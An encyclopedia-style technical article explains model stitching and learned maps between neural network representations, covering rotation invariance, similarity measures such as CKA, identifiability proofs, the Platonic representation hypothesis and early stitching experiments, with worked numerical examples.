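# Model stitching and learned mappings between neural network representations

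## What it means to map one network's representation onto another's

A mapping between neural network representations is a function that converts the internal numbers of one trained network (the source network) into those of another (the receiving network). Researchers fit this function by running the same inputs through both networks and finding a rule that links the two sets of numbers. Some want to know whether separately trained networks have learned the same things. Others want to reuse a tool built on an old network's internals, such as a detector for harmful requests, with a new network. Model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, is one way to fit and test a mapping.

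### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of trained weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on the resulting list, which is the layer's activation for a given input to the network. Each entry in the list is a "neuron", and the activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Many inputs give a cloud of points. The layer's representation is the way activations vary across inputs, meaning which inputs land close together and along which directions they differ. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write a representation as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron.

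Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a starting vector, its embedding. Each layer then computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, whereas an ordinary layer would replace them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its output back through another. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Since layers pass information to one another only through the stream, it is a natural place to attach a map between two language models.

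### Why a single coordinate has no fixed meaning

Suppose a very small network has a hidden layer that holds two numbers, (h₁, h₂), and its output is 2h₁ − h₂. Input A produces the activation (3, 1), so the output is 5. Input B produces (1, 2), so the output is 0.

Rotating the hidden layer by about 53 degrees replaces every (h₁, h₂) with (0.6h₁ − 0.8h₂, 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂). With the old output weights, the network would now give wrong answers, but changing those weights from (2, −1) to (2, 1) compensates for the rotation and restores both outputs. Similarly, if we rescale h₁ by multiplying it by ten, dividing its output weight by ten keeps the outputs the same.

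| Network | Activation for A | Activation for B | Output weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 5 and 0 |
| Rotated | (1, 3) | (−1, 2) | (2, 1) | 5 and 0 |
| h₁ times ten | (30, 1) | (10, 2) | (0.2, −1) | 5 and 0 |

The original, rotated and rescaled networks all give the same output for any given input. But the first coordinate is above 2 for A and not B in the original network, for neither in the rotated one, and for both in the rescaled one.

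Multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves the output unchanged, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) state in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. In a network with two linear layers, weights W₁ and then W₂, the matrix can be built into the earlier weights, so QW₁ followed by W₂Q⁻¹ computes the same function as W₁ followed by W₂. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how much hidden activations can vary as a result. Their network had to link items to positions in a hierarchy, and they found weights that solve the task optimally while the items' hidden activations trace the shape of an elephant.

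Nonlinear layers leave less freedom to transform a representation without changing what the network computes. If a function acts on each neuron separately, applying a rotation before it generally has a different effect from applying the same rotation after it. The remaining freedom is mostly to reorder neurons and, for some functions, to rescale them. The residual stream can still be rotated, because every layer has a linear map between the stream and its nonlinear step, and that map can cancel the rotation.

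Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this invariance to rotation on a model with 200 million parameters. They replaced its normalization step, which rescales activations between layers, with one that treats all directions alike, then multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream by a random rotation or its transpose. The test loss, a measure of prediction error, barely changed from about 3.02 nats. Training from a different random seed changes it much more. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same invariance to rotate language models so that they can run on 4-bit numbers. The invariance is not exact with LayerNorm, a common normalization step that subtracts the mean of the coordinates and so singles out one direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to rewrite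 such a model into an equivalent one without this problem.

So the function does not depend on any particular coordinates, but some still stand out in trained models. In the 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates, which should not happen if the choice of coordinates were arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally attribute this to the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm that normalizes its updates coordinate by coordinate. Models they trained with random rotations built in performed essentially the same, so the extreme values look like a side effect of training that the model does not rely on.

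### Kinds of map, and how well they fit

An orthogonal map is a rotation, a reflection, or a combination of the two, and it preserves all distances and angles between activations. An invertible linear map may also stretch and shear the cloud of activations, as the tenfold rescaling did. An affine map multiplies by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector. Invertible affine maps are the most general kind that Klabunde and colleagues list among the usual standards of equivalence. Between layers of different widths, the matrix is rectangular, so it has no exact inverse and the map in each direction has to be fitted separately. A nonlinear map is any map that is not affine, in practice often a small neural network. It can bend the cloud and do some computation of its own, which makes a good fit harder to interpret because the map itself may have produced the match.

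The usual measure of fit is R², or variance explained. If t is the receiving network's activation for an input, t̂ the map's prediction of it and t̄ the average activation, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert t - \hat t \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert t - \bar t \rVert^2},$$

with both sums running over the inputs. A value of 1 means that the map reproduces all the variation, and 0 that it does no better than always guessing the average. R² depends on which network is the source. It also needs fresh inputs. A source layer with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs will normally allow a perfect linear fit to any target at all, so a high R² on the data used for fitting may mean nothing.

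### Probes and other specifications

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a frozen network's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation coordinates, adds a constant and compares the result with a threshold. Researchers often judge a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a probe moved to another network can keep its AUROC even when its old threshold is too low for the new scores and it flags every example.

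The weights of a linear probe also define a direction in activation space. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) recounts that researchers have used such directions to intervene as well as to measure. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations, which shifts the model's behaviour. A vector used this way is called a steering direction.

Probes belong to a wider class, which I'll-free terminology aside goes by the name of specifications here.

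<!-- Editing note: delete the one-sentence paragraph directly above ("Probes belong to a wider class..."). It is garbled, and the next paragraph replaces it. -->

A specification is any function on a network's activations that marks what to detect, prefer or avoid. Examples include probes, monitors that raise an alarm while a model is in use, and goals that rank situations by how the network represents them.

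A specification is easy to carry from one network to another when the change of coordinates between them is known exactly. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, write the new probe as f′ = f ∘ g⁻¹, where g is the change of coordinates and f is the old probe. The new activation is converted back into the old coordinates, and then the old probe is applied. In the rotated network above, "h₁ is above 2" becomes "0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second is above 2". That gives 3 for input A and 1 for input B, the original values. Moving a specification to the receiving network therefore requires a map from that network's activations back to the source's. When two networks were trained separately, g is unknown and may not exist, so researchers have to estimate a map from examples. The carried specification is then only as good as the estimate is where small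 errors would change the specification's result.

### A goal whose world model has been replaced

De Blanc (2011) described the same difficulty earlier for artificial agents in general, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. If an agent's goal refers to the states of its world model, and the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may have no clear meaning in the new model. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, understood as the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

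Researchers can test a version of this question on trained networks. One network's activations represent the old terms, another's represent the new terms, and a fitted map is the proposed translation. A probe or a reward function represents the goal, though a probe for sentiment is much simpler than an agent's goal. The experiment does not depend on whether a neural network contains a world model that can be separated from the rest of its computation, which is disputed. The activations exist either way, and many specifications have labels that researchers can use to check the translated version.

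### Geometry, performance and verdicts

To say that a map "works" can mean that it preserves the geometry of the representation, performance on a task, or whether a given specification holds. A map can meet one of these criteria but not another.

Geometry is the arrangement of the points. A common score for it is linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks. Let X and Y hold the activations of two layers for the same inputs, one row per input, with the average of each column subtracted. Then

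$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where ‖·‖ with the subscript F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In effect the formula lists how similar each pair of inputs is within one network, makes the same list for the other, and compares the lists on a scale from 0 to 1. Linear CKA ignores rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, and it nearly ignores directions along which the activations vary little. Raw scores also need a baseline. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that even unrelated representations get higher scores as layers grow wide relative to the number of inputs, and they correct for it by shuffling which input goes with which and measuring what similarity remains.

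Two networks can give the same answers even when their representations differ in geometry. Suppose the two coordinates of the small network vary independently and by equal amounts. Stretching one of them tenfold lowers linear CKA from 1 to about 0.71, but adjusting the output weight to compensate leaves all the network's answers unchanged. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that some pairs of representations support the same function even as their linear CKA tends to zero. Conversely, two networks can have identical hidden layers and compute different things from them.

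Two representations can also have a high geometric similarity score when a linear probe does much worse on one than on the other. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components (the directions of variation, ranked by size) from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. The difference from the original layer, as measured by CKA, exceeded the difference between two BERT models with different random seeds only after 97% of the components were gone. By then the accuracy of a linear sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%.

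Good performance on a task also doesn't guarantee that a map preserves verdicts, because the task may not need the distinction that the specification draws. In the small network, the activations (3, 1) and (1, −3) both lead to the output 5. A map that merged them into one point would not hurt performance on the task, but the rule "h₁ is above 2", which holds only for the first, could no longer be applied correctly to both. Conversely, a map may distort distances badly and still preserve every verdict, as the tenfold stretch does once the rule has been translated.

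Whether a map preserves outputs therefore always depends on which probes are specified, since it may preserve one probe's outputs but not another's. It also depends on the inputs. Klabunde and colleagues caution that two models can agree on a test set because its inputs are easy to classify, yet differ on inputs unlike their training data. Similarly, a transferred probe that agrees with the original on familiar text may still disagree with it on unfamiliar text.

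## Why two trained networks might be related by a simple map

Two separately trained networks need not be related by a simple map. But if they have the same width and always give the same output scores, it can be proved that, under mild conditions, a single invertible linear map relates their final activations. There is no such proof for networks with different kinds of output, such as a vision model and a language model. For these, the evidence for a simple relation comes from measurements, and researchers disagree about what the measurements show.

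### Networks with identical outputs

Most networks end in a readout, a matrix that turns the last hidden activation into one score per possible output, such as each token in a language model's vocabulary. Let h(x) be the source network's final activation for input x and U its readout matrix, and let t(x) and V be the receiving network's final activation and readout matrix. Both activations have d coordinates. Lee and Kondor assume that U and V have rank d, so every direction in activation space affects some score. They also assume that the activations h(x) span the space, so they don't all lie in a smaller subspace. They prove that if Uh(x) = Vt(x) for every input, there is exactly one invertible matrix G such that t(x) = Gh(x) for every input. The networks may differ in architecture, training and everything else before the last layer.

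The proof needs only basic linear algebra:

1. Since V has rank d, it has d linearly independent rows. Call the square matrix of those rows V′, and call the matching rows of the source readout U′.
2. The scores are equal, so V′t(x) = U′h(x). V′ has an inverse, which gives t(x) = Gh(x) with G = V′⁻¹U′. The input x does not appear in G, so one matrix works for all inputs.
3. Putting this back into the full set of scores gives VGh(x) = Uh(x) for every input. Two matrices that agree on a set of vectors spanning the space are equal, so VG = U.
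4. U has rank d, and a product cannot have a higher rank than either factor. G therefore has rank d, and it is invertible.
5. Any other matrix that sends every h(x) to t(x) would agree with G on the same spanning set, so it would be G.

For example, suppose the small network from the previous section has a second output, h₁ + h₂, in addition to the original 2h₁ − h₂. Suppose also that another network has the outputs t₁ + t₂ and t₂, and that the two networks' scores match.

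| Network | Outputs | Activation for A | Activation for B | Scores for A | Scores for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 2h₁ − h₂ and h₁ + h₂ | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 5 and 4 | 0 and 3 |
| Receiving | t₁ + t₂ and t₂ | (1, 4) | (−3, 3) | 5 and 4 | 0 and 3 |

Here the proof gives

$$G = V^{-1}U = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -2\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

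and G does send (3, 1) to (1, 4) and (1, 2) to (−3, 3). Those two pairs of activations would be enough to find G without seeing either readout, which is why fitting a map to paired activations can work. The inverse map gives h₁ = (t₁ + 2t₂)/3, so the probe "h₁ is above 2" becomes "(t₁ + 2t₂)/3 is above 2". It gives 3 for A and 1 for B, as before.

The original network has only one output, so it fails the rank condition. A map could therefore merge (3, 1) and (1, −3) without changing that output.

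Language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two networks that give the same probabilities must have the same differences between scores, but not necessarily the same scores. The argument still works if the differences between readout vectors span the d-dimensional activation space, which requires at least d + 1 outputs. If the readout also adds a bias to each score, the map between activations may include a fixed shift, making it affine.

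This freedom limits which kinds of probe make sense. A probe rewritten for an equivalent network should still belong to the same family of probes. Otherwise, a property could seem readable in one network but not in the other. Lee and Kondor prove that, among families of continuous probes with finitely many adjustable coefficients that enter linearly, only the polynomials up to a given degree meet this requirement. Linear probes are the case of degree 1. In a test with 64 dimensions, they rewrote a quadratic probe for 20 random affine changes of coordinates, and its scores changed by no more than about 10⁻¹¹. A probe restricted to 50 particular products of coordinates did far worse than guessing the average (R² of −18.3) when the coordinates changed but the choice of products stayed the same.

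### The older identifiability result

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the distribution it produces determines its parameters. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense, because swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the parameters but not the function. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) studied a weaker property, whether the distribution determines the representation up to a linear map. They considered models in which the probability of output y given input x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the final activation and g(y) is a vector for the output. GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT all have this form.

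Their proof takes the logarithm of the ratio of two output probabilities. The softmax total cancels, leaving (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x), which must be the same in both models. Taking d such pairs of outputs gives a system of linear equations like the one in step 2 above. The differences g(y₁) − g(y₂) must be linearly independent, which they call the diversity condition. A classifier with ten classes and a final layer of 512 dimensions cannot meet it, but GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. For softmax models, the linear-head theorem is close to a restatement of this result, which built on work in nonlinear independent component analysis. Lee and Kondor mainly add the consequences for probes.

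Roeder and colleagues also looked at trained models, whose outputs agree only roughly. They trained a word-embedding model twice with two-dimensional representations and fitted a linear map between the two sets of representations. After mapping, the two sets nearly coincided. Across their experiments, the match improved with more data, larger networks and longer training.

### Earlier layers and unequal widths

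The proof requires a linear readout, so it doesn't cover earlier activations, which reach the output through nonlinear layers. For example, one network could store a quantity q at a middle layer while another stores q³ and takes the cube root later. Their outputs can be identical, but no affine map turns q into q³ over a whole range of values. Lee and Kondor suggest that the later computation may constrain middle layers similarly, but they leave finding those constraints to future work. This gap is large in practice because researchers often apply probes and steering directions to middle layers.

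If both networks met the rank and spanning conditions, the table of all their scores would have rank equal to each network's width, so networks with identical scores would have equal widths. A wider network that exactly matches a narrower one's scores must therefore either leave some directions unused or have directions that don't affect any score. Unused directions do little harm, but a direction that doesn't affect the scores could hold information that the narrower network lacks, and a probe that reads it may have no counterpart in the narrower network.

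### Networks that nearly agree

Separately trained networks never agree exactly, so the useful question is how fast the guarantee weakens. Lee and Kondor give an approximate version for raw scores. Suppose the squared difference between the two networks' score vectors averages at most ε² over a set D of inputs. Let σ₀ be the smallest singular value of V, which is the least factor by which the receiving readout stretches any direction. With G = V⁺U, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V,

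$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\lVert t(x)-Gh(x)\rVert^2 \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_0^2}.$$

In the two-dimensional example, σ₀ is about 0.62, so a typical score difference of 0.1 allows a typical activation error of at most 0.16. If the readout shrank some direction a hundredfold, the same score difference would allow a typical error of up to 10. The guarantee is weakest for directions that barely affect the output, and a monitor may well depend on one of them.

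In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have final activations that are far from linearly related. KL divergence measures how close the models' probabilities are by averaging the log ratio between them, weighted by one model's probabilities.

The construction gives each label a vector of length ρ and places each input's activation nearest to the vector for its predicted label. A second model uses the same label vectors but shuffles which label each belongs to, and each activation moves with its label's vector, keeping the same angle to it. For some shuffles, no linear map relates the two sets of activations. Raising ρ makes both models so confident in the same labels that the divergence between their predictions approaches zero, without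 changing the activations. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related activations, never exceeded about 0.001.

The two results are compatible because they use different measures of agreement. KL divergence gives almost no weight to outputs that both models consider very unlikely, while Lee and Kondor's ε counts every score equally. In the shuffled models, the score differences and σ₀ both grow in proportion to ρ, so ε²/σ₀² never shrinks. Training is more like the KL case, since the usual loss depends on the probability of the correct answer and hardly at all on how a model ranks the implausible ones. Nielsen and colleagues prove as a corollary that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have very different representations.

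They found a milder version in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Two training runs with two-dimensional final layers reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between automobiles and ships and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. The mean canonical correlation between the two runs was 0.55. The example shows that similar test loss does not guarantee similar representations. It does not show that models with nearly identical distributions often differ this way, because the divergence between these two was about 1.1 and two dimensions leave little room for ten classes.

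Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance, based on how the models' log probabilities vary across inputs and labels. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between the representations, which is 0 for a perfect match, is at most 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions in the representation. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, ε would have to be below about 0.00012 for the bound to be informative, and even their CIFAR-10 models were too far apart. The results were more encouraging in their small synthetic experiments, which used up to twenty training runs at each width from 16 to 256. Wider networks were closer in this distance and had more similar representations.

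### From alignment to stitching error

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, bound the error of a stitched network by how well the two representations align. Their theorem assumes squared loss, a linear stitching layer (the map that joins the two networks), and late layers that are κ-Lipschitz, meaning that moving their input by some distance moves their output by at most κ times as much. Let R be the receiving network's own error, and let Ã be the mean squared error left by the best linear prediction of its activations from the source's. Then the best stitched network has an error of at most

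$$R + \kappa^2\tilde A + 2\kappa\sqrt{\tilde A R} = \left(\sqrt{R}+\kappa\sqrt{\tilde A}\right)^2.$$

With R = 0.04 and Ã = 0.01, the bound is 0.16 for κ = 2 and 4.84 for κ = 20. Late layers that strongly amplify small changes can therefore make the bound useless.

Ã is related to kernel alignment, of which linear CKA is the centred version. Kernel alignment measures how much the main directions of variation in the two networks overlap, weighting each overlap by the amount of variation in both. Ã depends on the same overlaps but weights them only by the variation in the receiving network. More overlap makes Ã smaller, but the kernel alignment score does not determine its value.

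The same reasoning applies to a linear probe on the receiving network's activations. If the probe's weight vector is w, replacing the true activations with mapped ones produces a mean squared change in its score of at most ‖w‖²Ã. A small average error can still change the probe's classification of inputs close to the threshold.

Good alignment therefore implies good stitching, but Insulla and colleagues note that the converse does not hold. If only a linear readout follows the stitching layer, the two combine into a new readout for the source network. The best stitched network then does as well as the source network with its own best readout, however different the two representations are.

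### The Platonic representation hypothesis

None of these theorems explains why a vision model and a language model should resemble each other, since they do not share outputs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that such models do resemble each other, and increasingly so, because networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and text as shadows of the same world.

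Their main measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, they list the k other inputs that each network represents most similarly, then compute the fraction that the two lists share. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks from a standard benchmark had more similar representations. To compare vision with language, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to the vision models and the captions to the language models. The overlap increased roughly linearly with the quality of the language model, and more detailed captions also increased it.

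Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world of discrete events in which each kind of observation, such as a picture or a sentence, corresponds one-to-one with an event. Some networks learn to tell whether two observations occur close together. At their optimum, the inner product of two activations equals, up to a constant,

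$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. One-to-one observations keep these probabilities unchanged, so networks trained on pictures and on text end up with the same inner products apart from the constant. Once each cloud is centred, equal inner products imply that the clouds differ only by an orthogonal map.

Real observations are not one-to-one. Huh and colleagues point out that language may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". The measured agreement was also low, at most 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs when they repeated the comparison. At those settings, a score of 0.16 means that two lists of ten neighbours share between one and two entries on average, compared with about 0.1 by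 chance. The resemblance is therefore real but limited, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a substantial difference.

Even if two networks' representations fully converged, the map between them would not have to be simple. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform". Whether that transform is a rotation, a general linear map or something else depends on further assumptions.

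### Tests and objections

Gröger and colleagues repeated the vision-language comparison on 204 pairs of models, using their shuffling correction for depth as well as layer width. Depth matters because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely. The team therefore ran the same search on the shuffled data. After the correction, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Even SVCCA, which allows linear maps between the main directions of variation, lost its upward trend. But nearest-neighbour overlap kept a correlation of about 0.85. The team proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks come to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

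This is limited support for a simple map, because gently bending a cloud of points keeps most neighbours together but can turn the flat boundary of a linear probe into a curved one.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also challenge the neighbour evidence. When they used more data, the overlap collapsed unless they increased k in proportion, and among recent language models it no longer rose with ability. They conclude that the models share coarse structure, but find no evidence of fine-grained convergence. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, because adding inputs while keeping k fixed restricts the comparison to closer neighbours. Among a thousand pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a dog may be other dogs, but among a million they may be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, details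 that a short caption would not mention. This explains why the score falls, but it does not show that the models share the finer structure. The original result used ten neighbours out of 1,024, about 1% of the data, so it shows some agreement at that scale but does not test smaller differences.

The alignment score for two models also depends on the inputs used to test them. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how similarly vision models represent individual images, and finds that selecting images by this measure changes how well vision and language models align.

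Other critics object to the claim that representations converge on reality. Current models learn largely from photographs and text that people made, which could make their representations similar even if they aren't converging on the world itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across kinds of data but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint in terms of a probability distribution over events. The paper objects that a distribution is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. This is a problem for the hypothesis as stated, but not for the measurements. A map between two networks can be useful whether or not either network represents reality accurately.

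*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an objection that affects probes more directly. Philosophers call it the disjunction problem. An internal state that correlates with dogs may also correlate with "dogs or wolves", and the correlation alone does not settle which it represents. Measures of similarity between networks rely on such correlations. If no test image shows a wolf, a "dog" probe and its translation could agree on every image even if only one of them would respond to a wolf.

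## How model stitching works

In model stitching, researchers feed the source network's activations through a small trained map into the late layers of the receiving network, then measure how well the combination performs. This tests whether the receiving network can use the mapped activations, whereas similarity scores such as linear CKA only compare the two networks' activations.

### The procedure

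1. Take two trained networks and freeze their weights.
2. Cut each network at a chosen layer. Keep the source network's layers up to its cut and the receiving network's layers after its own cut.
3. Insert a stitching layer T between the two parts. Its input has the width of the source layer and its output has the width of the receiving layer.
4. Fit T on training inputs while everything else stays fixed.
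5. Run the stitched network on fresh inputs and compare it with the originals.

Let h(x) be the source activation at the cut, t(x) the receiving network's own activation at its cut, and r the receiving network's remaining layers. The receiving network computes r(t(x)), and the stitched network computes

$$F(x) = r(T(h(x))).$$

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) calls the resulting increase in error the stitching penalty. If the receiving network misclassifies 5% of test images and the stitched one 8%, the penalty is 3 percentage points. If the penalty is zero, the source's early layers work as well for the task as the receiving network's own. The penalty can be negative, and it usually changes when the two networks swap roles. T maps from the source network to the receiving network, the opposite direction to the map used to transfer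 a probe.

Most experiments cut both networks at the same depth, but two networks with n layers each offer n² pairs of cuts. In *KLAS*, Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026) stitch vision models of different sizes to get networks that need an intermediate amount of compute. They choose the cuts by training a linear probe after every block and comparing the probes' predicted class probabilities. On one family of models, this method recovered 89% of the cuts in a stitching they already knew to work well, while choosing by CKA recovered 5.5%.

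### The stitching layer and its limits

A convolutional layer outputs a grid of positions with the same set of channels at each one. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid outputs 65,536 numbers, so an unrestricted matrix between two such layers would have about 4.3 billion weights. The usual stitching layer is a 1×1 convolution, which applies a single 64 × 64 matrix at every position and needs 4,096 weights and 64 offsets. It can change which channels represent a wheel at the bottom left of the picture, but it can't move that information to another position. For transformers, the equivalent is one matrix applied separately to each token. Bansal and colleagues used a 768 × 768 matrix for a vision transformer, whose tokens are patches of an image.

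The stitching layer has to be simple because a powerful one could learn the task itself. Using no layer is too strict, since it fails even when two networks differ only in the order of their neurons. Retraining all the late layers is too lenient. Bansal and colleagues found that it can fail to distinguish a trained source network from an untrained one.

One study checked its stitching layers by using an untrained network as the source. The penalty was high at late cuts but low at early ones, so a low penalty at an early cut is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

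Another useful control is to stitch a network to itself. If both cuts are at the same layer, leaving the activations unchanged preserves the network's performance, so any loss must come from the set-up or the training. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) applies this control to classifiers of particle jets, which are sprays of particles produced by collisions. The stitching layer had 16,512 parameters, and the source network passed a single summary vector to blocks that had learned to process whole sequences of tokens. Networks stitched to themselves kept between 29% and 99% of their performance, depending on the depth of the cut. At the worst depth, a poor result between two different networks would therefore not show that their representations differ.

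### Three fitting objectives

In task loss matching, researchers fit T so that the stitched network gives the correct answers. With inputs xᵢ, labels yᵢ and a loss ℓ such as cross-entropy, they minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell\big(r(T(h(x_i))),\, y_i\big).$$

The gradient passes back through the frozen layers r to reach T. A second objective replaces the labels with the receiving network's own outputs:

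$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell\big(r(T(h(x_i))),\, r(t(x_i))\big).$$

This rewards imitating the receiving network, including its mistakes, and needs no labels. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) treated it as a version of task loss matching and found that the two gave very similar results.

Direct matching leaves out the late layers altogether and minimizes

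$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert T(h(x_i)) - t(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

For an affine T, this is ordinary least squares and has an exact formula. The matrix H holds the source activations, with one row per input and an added column of ones for the offset, and the matrix Y holds the receiving activations. The best map is M = H⁺Y, where H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H. If T has to be orthogonal, H has no column of ones, and the best map is UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of HᵀY.

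### A fit by hand

Suppose each layer has one neuron, and three inputs give source activations of 0, 1 and 2. An affine map has the form T(h) = mh + b. Setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero gives two equations:

$$m\sum h^2 + b\sum h = \sum ht, \qquad m\sum h + 3b = \sum t.$$

If the receiving activations are 1, 3 and 5, the equations are 5m + 3b = 13 and 3m + 3b = 9. Subtracting the second from the first gives m = 2, and then b = 1. The map 2h + 1 reproduces all three activations exactly.

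Now suppose the third receiving activation is 11. The equations become 5m + 3b = 25 and 3m + 3b = 15, so m = 5 and b = 0. The best map is 5h, which misses every target by 1 or 2. Suppose the receiving network's late layers output "yes" whenever the activation is above 4.

| Source activation | Receiving activation | 5h | 2h + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no) | 0 (no) | 1 (no) |
| 1 | 3 (no) | 5 (yes) | 3 (no) |
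| 2 | 11 (yes) | 10 (yes) | 5 (yes) |
| Total squared error | | 6 | 36 |
| R² | | 0.89 | 0.36 |

The least-squares map, 5h, gets the second input wrong. The old map, 2h + 1, has six times the squared error but gets every answer right, so it is better by task accuracy. However, a monitor that raises an alarm when the same neuron exceeds 8 should respond to the third input, and it would do so only with 5h.

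### The first stitched networks

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching and called the combined networks "Franken-CNNs". The receiving network was AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The three source networks had similar structures, but one was trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scenes such as kitchens and beaches) and one on both. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted the stitching layers by minimizing the task loss on ImageNet and measured the percentage of images that each combination misclassified. AlexNet alone misclassified 43%.

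| Cut after convolutional layer | ImageNet source | Source trained on both | Places source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a stitching layer, the error was above 99%, so the networks' channels were not directly compatible. A linear map made the first layers interchangeable, even when the networks were trained on different data. The error rose with depth for every source network, but much more for the one trained on Places. A network trained to classify scenes may discard differences between dog breeds by its fifth layer, and no later map can restore them.

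Lenc and Vedaldi also found that direct matching and task loss gave different results in a related experiment, in which they fitted maps to compensate for turning the image upside down. From the third layer on, maps fitted to match the activations reproduced those activations more closely, but maps fitted by task loss led to fewer classification errors.

### Good networks and better ones

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. They trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture but different random seeds. Stitching a pair at any layer raised error by at most about 3 points, whether the two networks had trained on the same images or on separate sets.

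Bansal and colleagues then stitched networks that had been trained in different ways. Three self-supervised networks had learned from ImageNet pictures without labels, with only a linear classifier added at the end. When their early layers were stitched into a network trained on labels, accuracy fell by at most 5 points, wherever the networks were joined. In a smaller, similar experiment, the drop never exceeded 3 points, although CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers. Bansal and colleagues conclude that these networks differ mainly in directions that the classification task does not need. Those directions could still matter to a probe.

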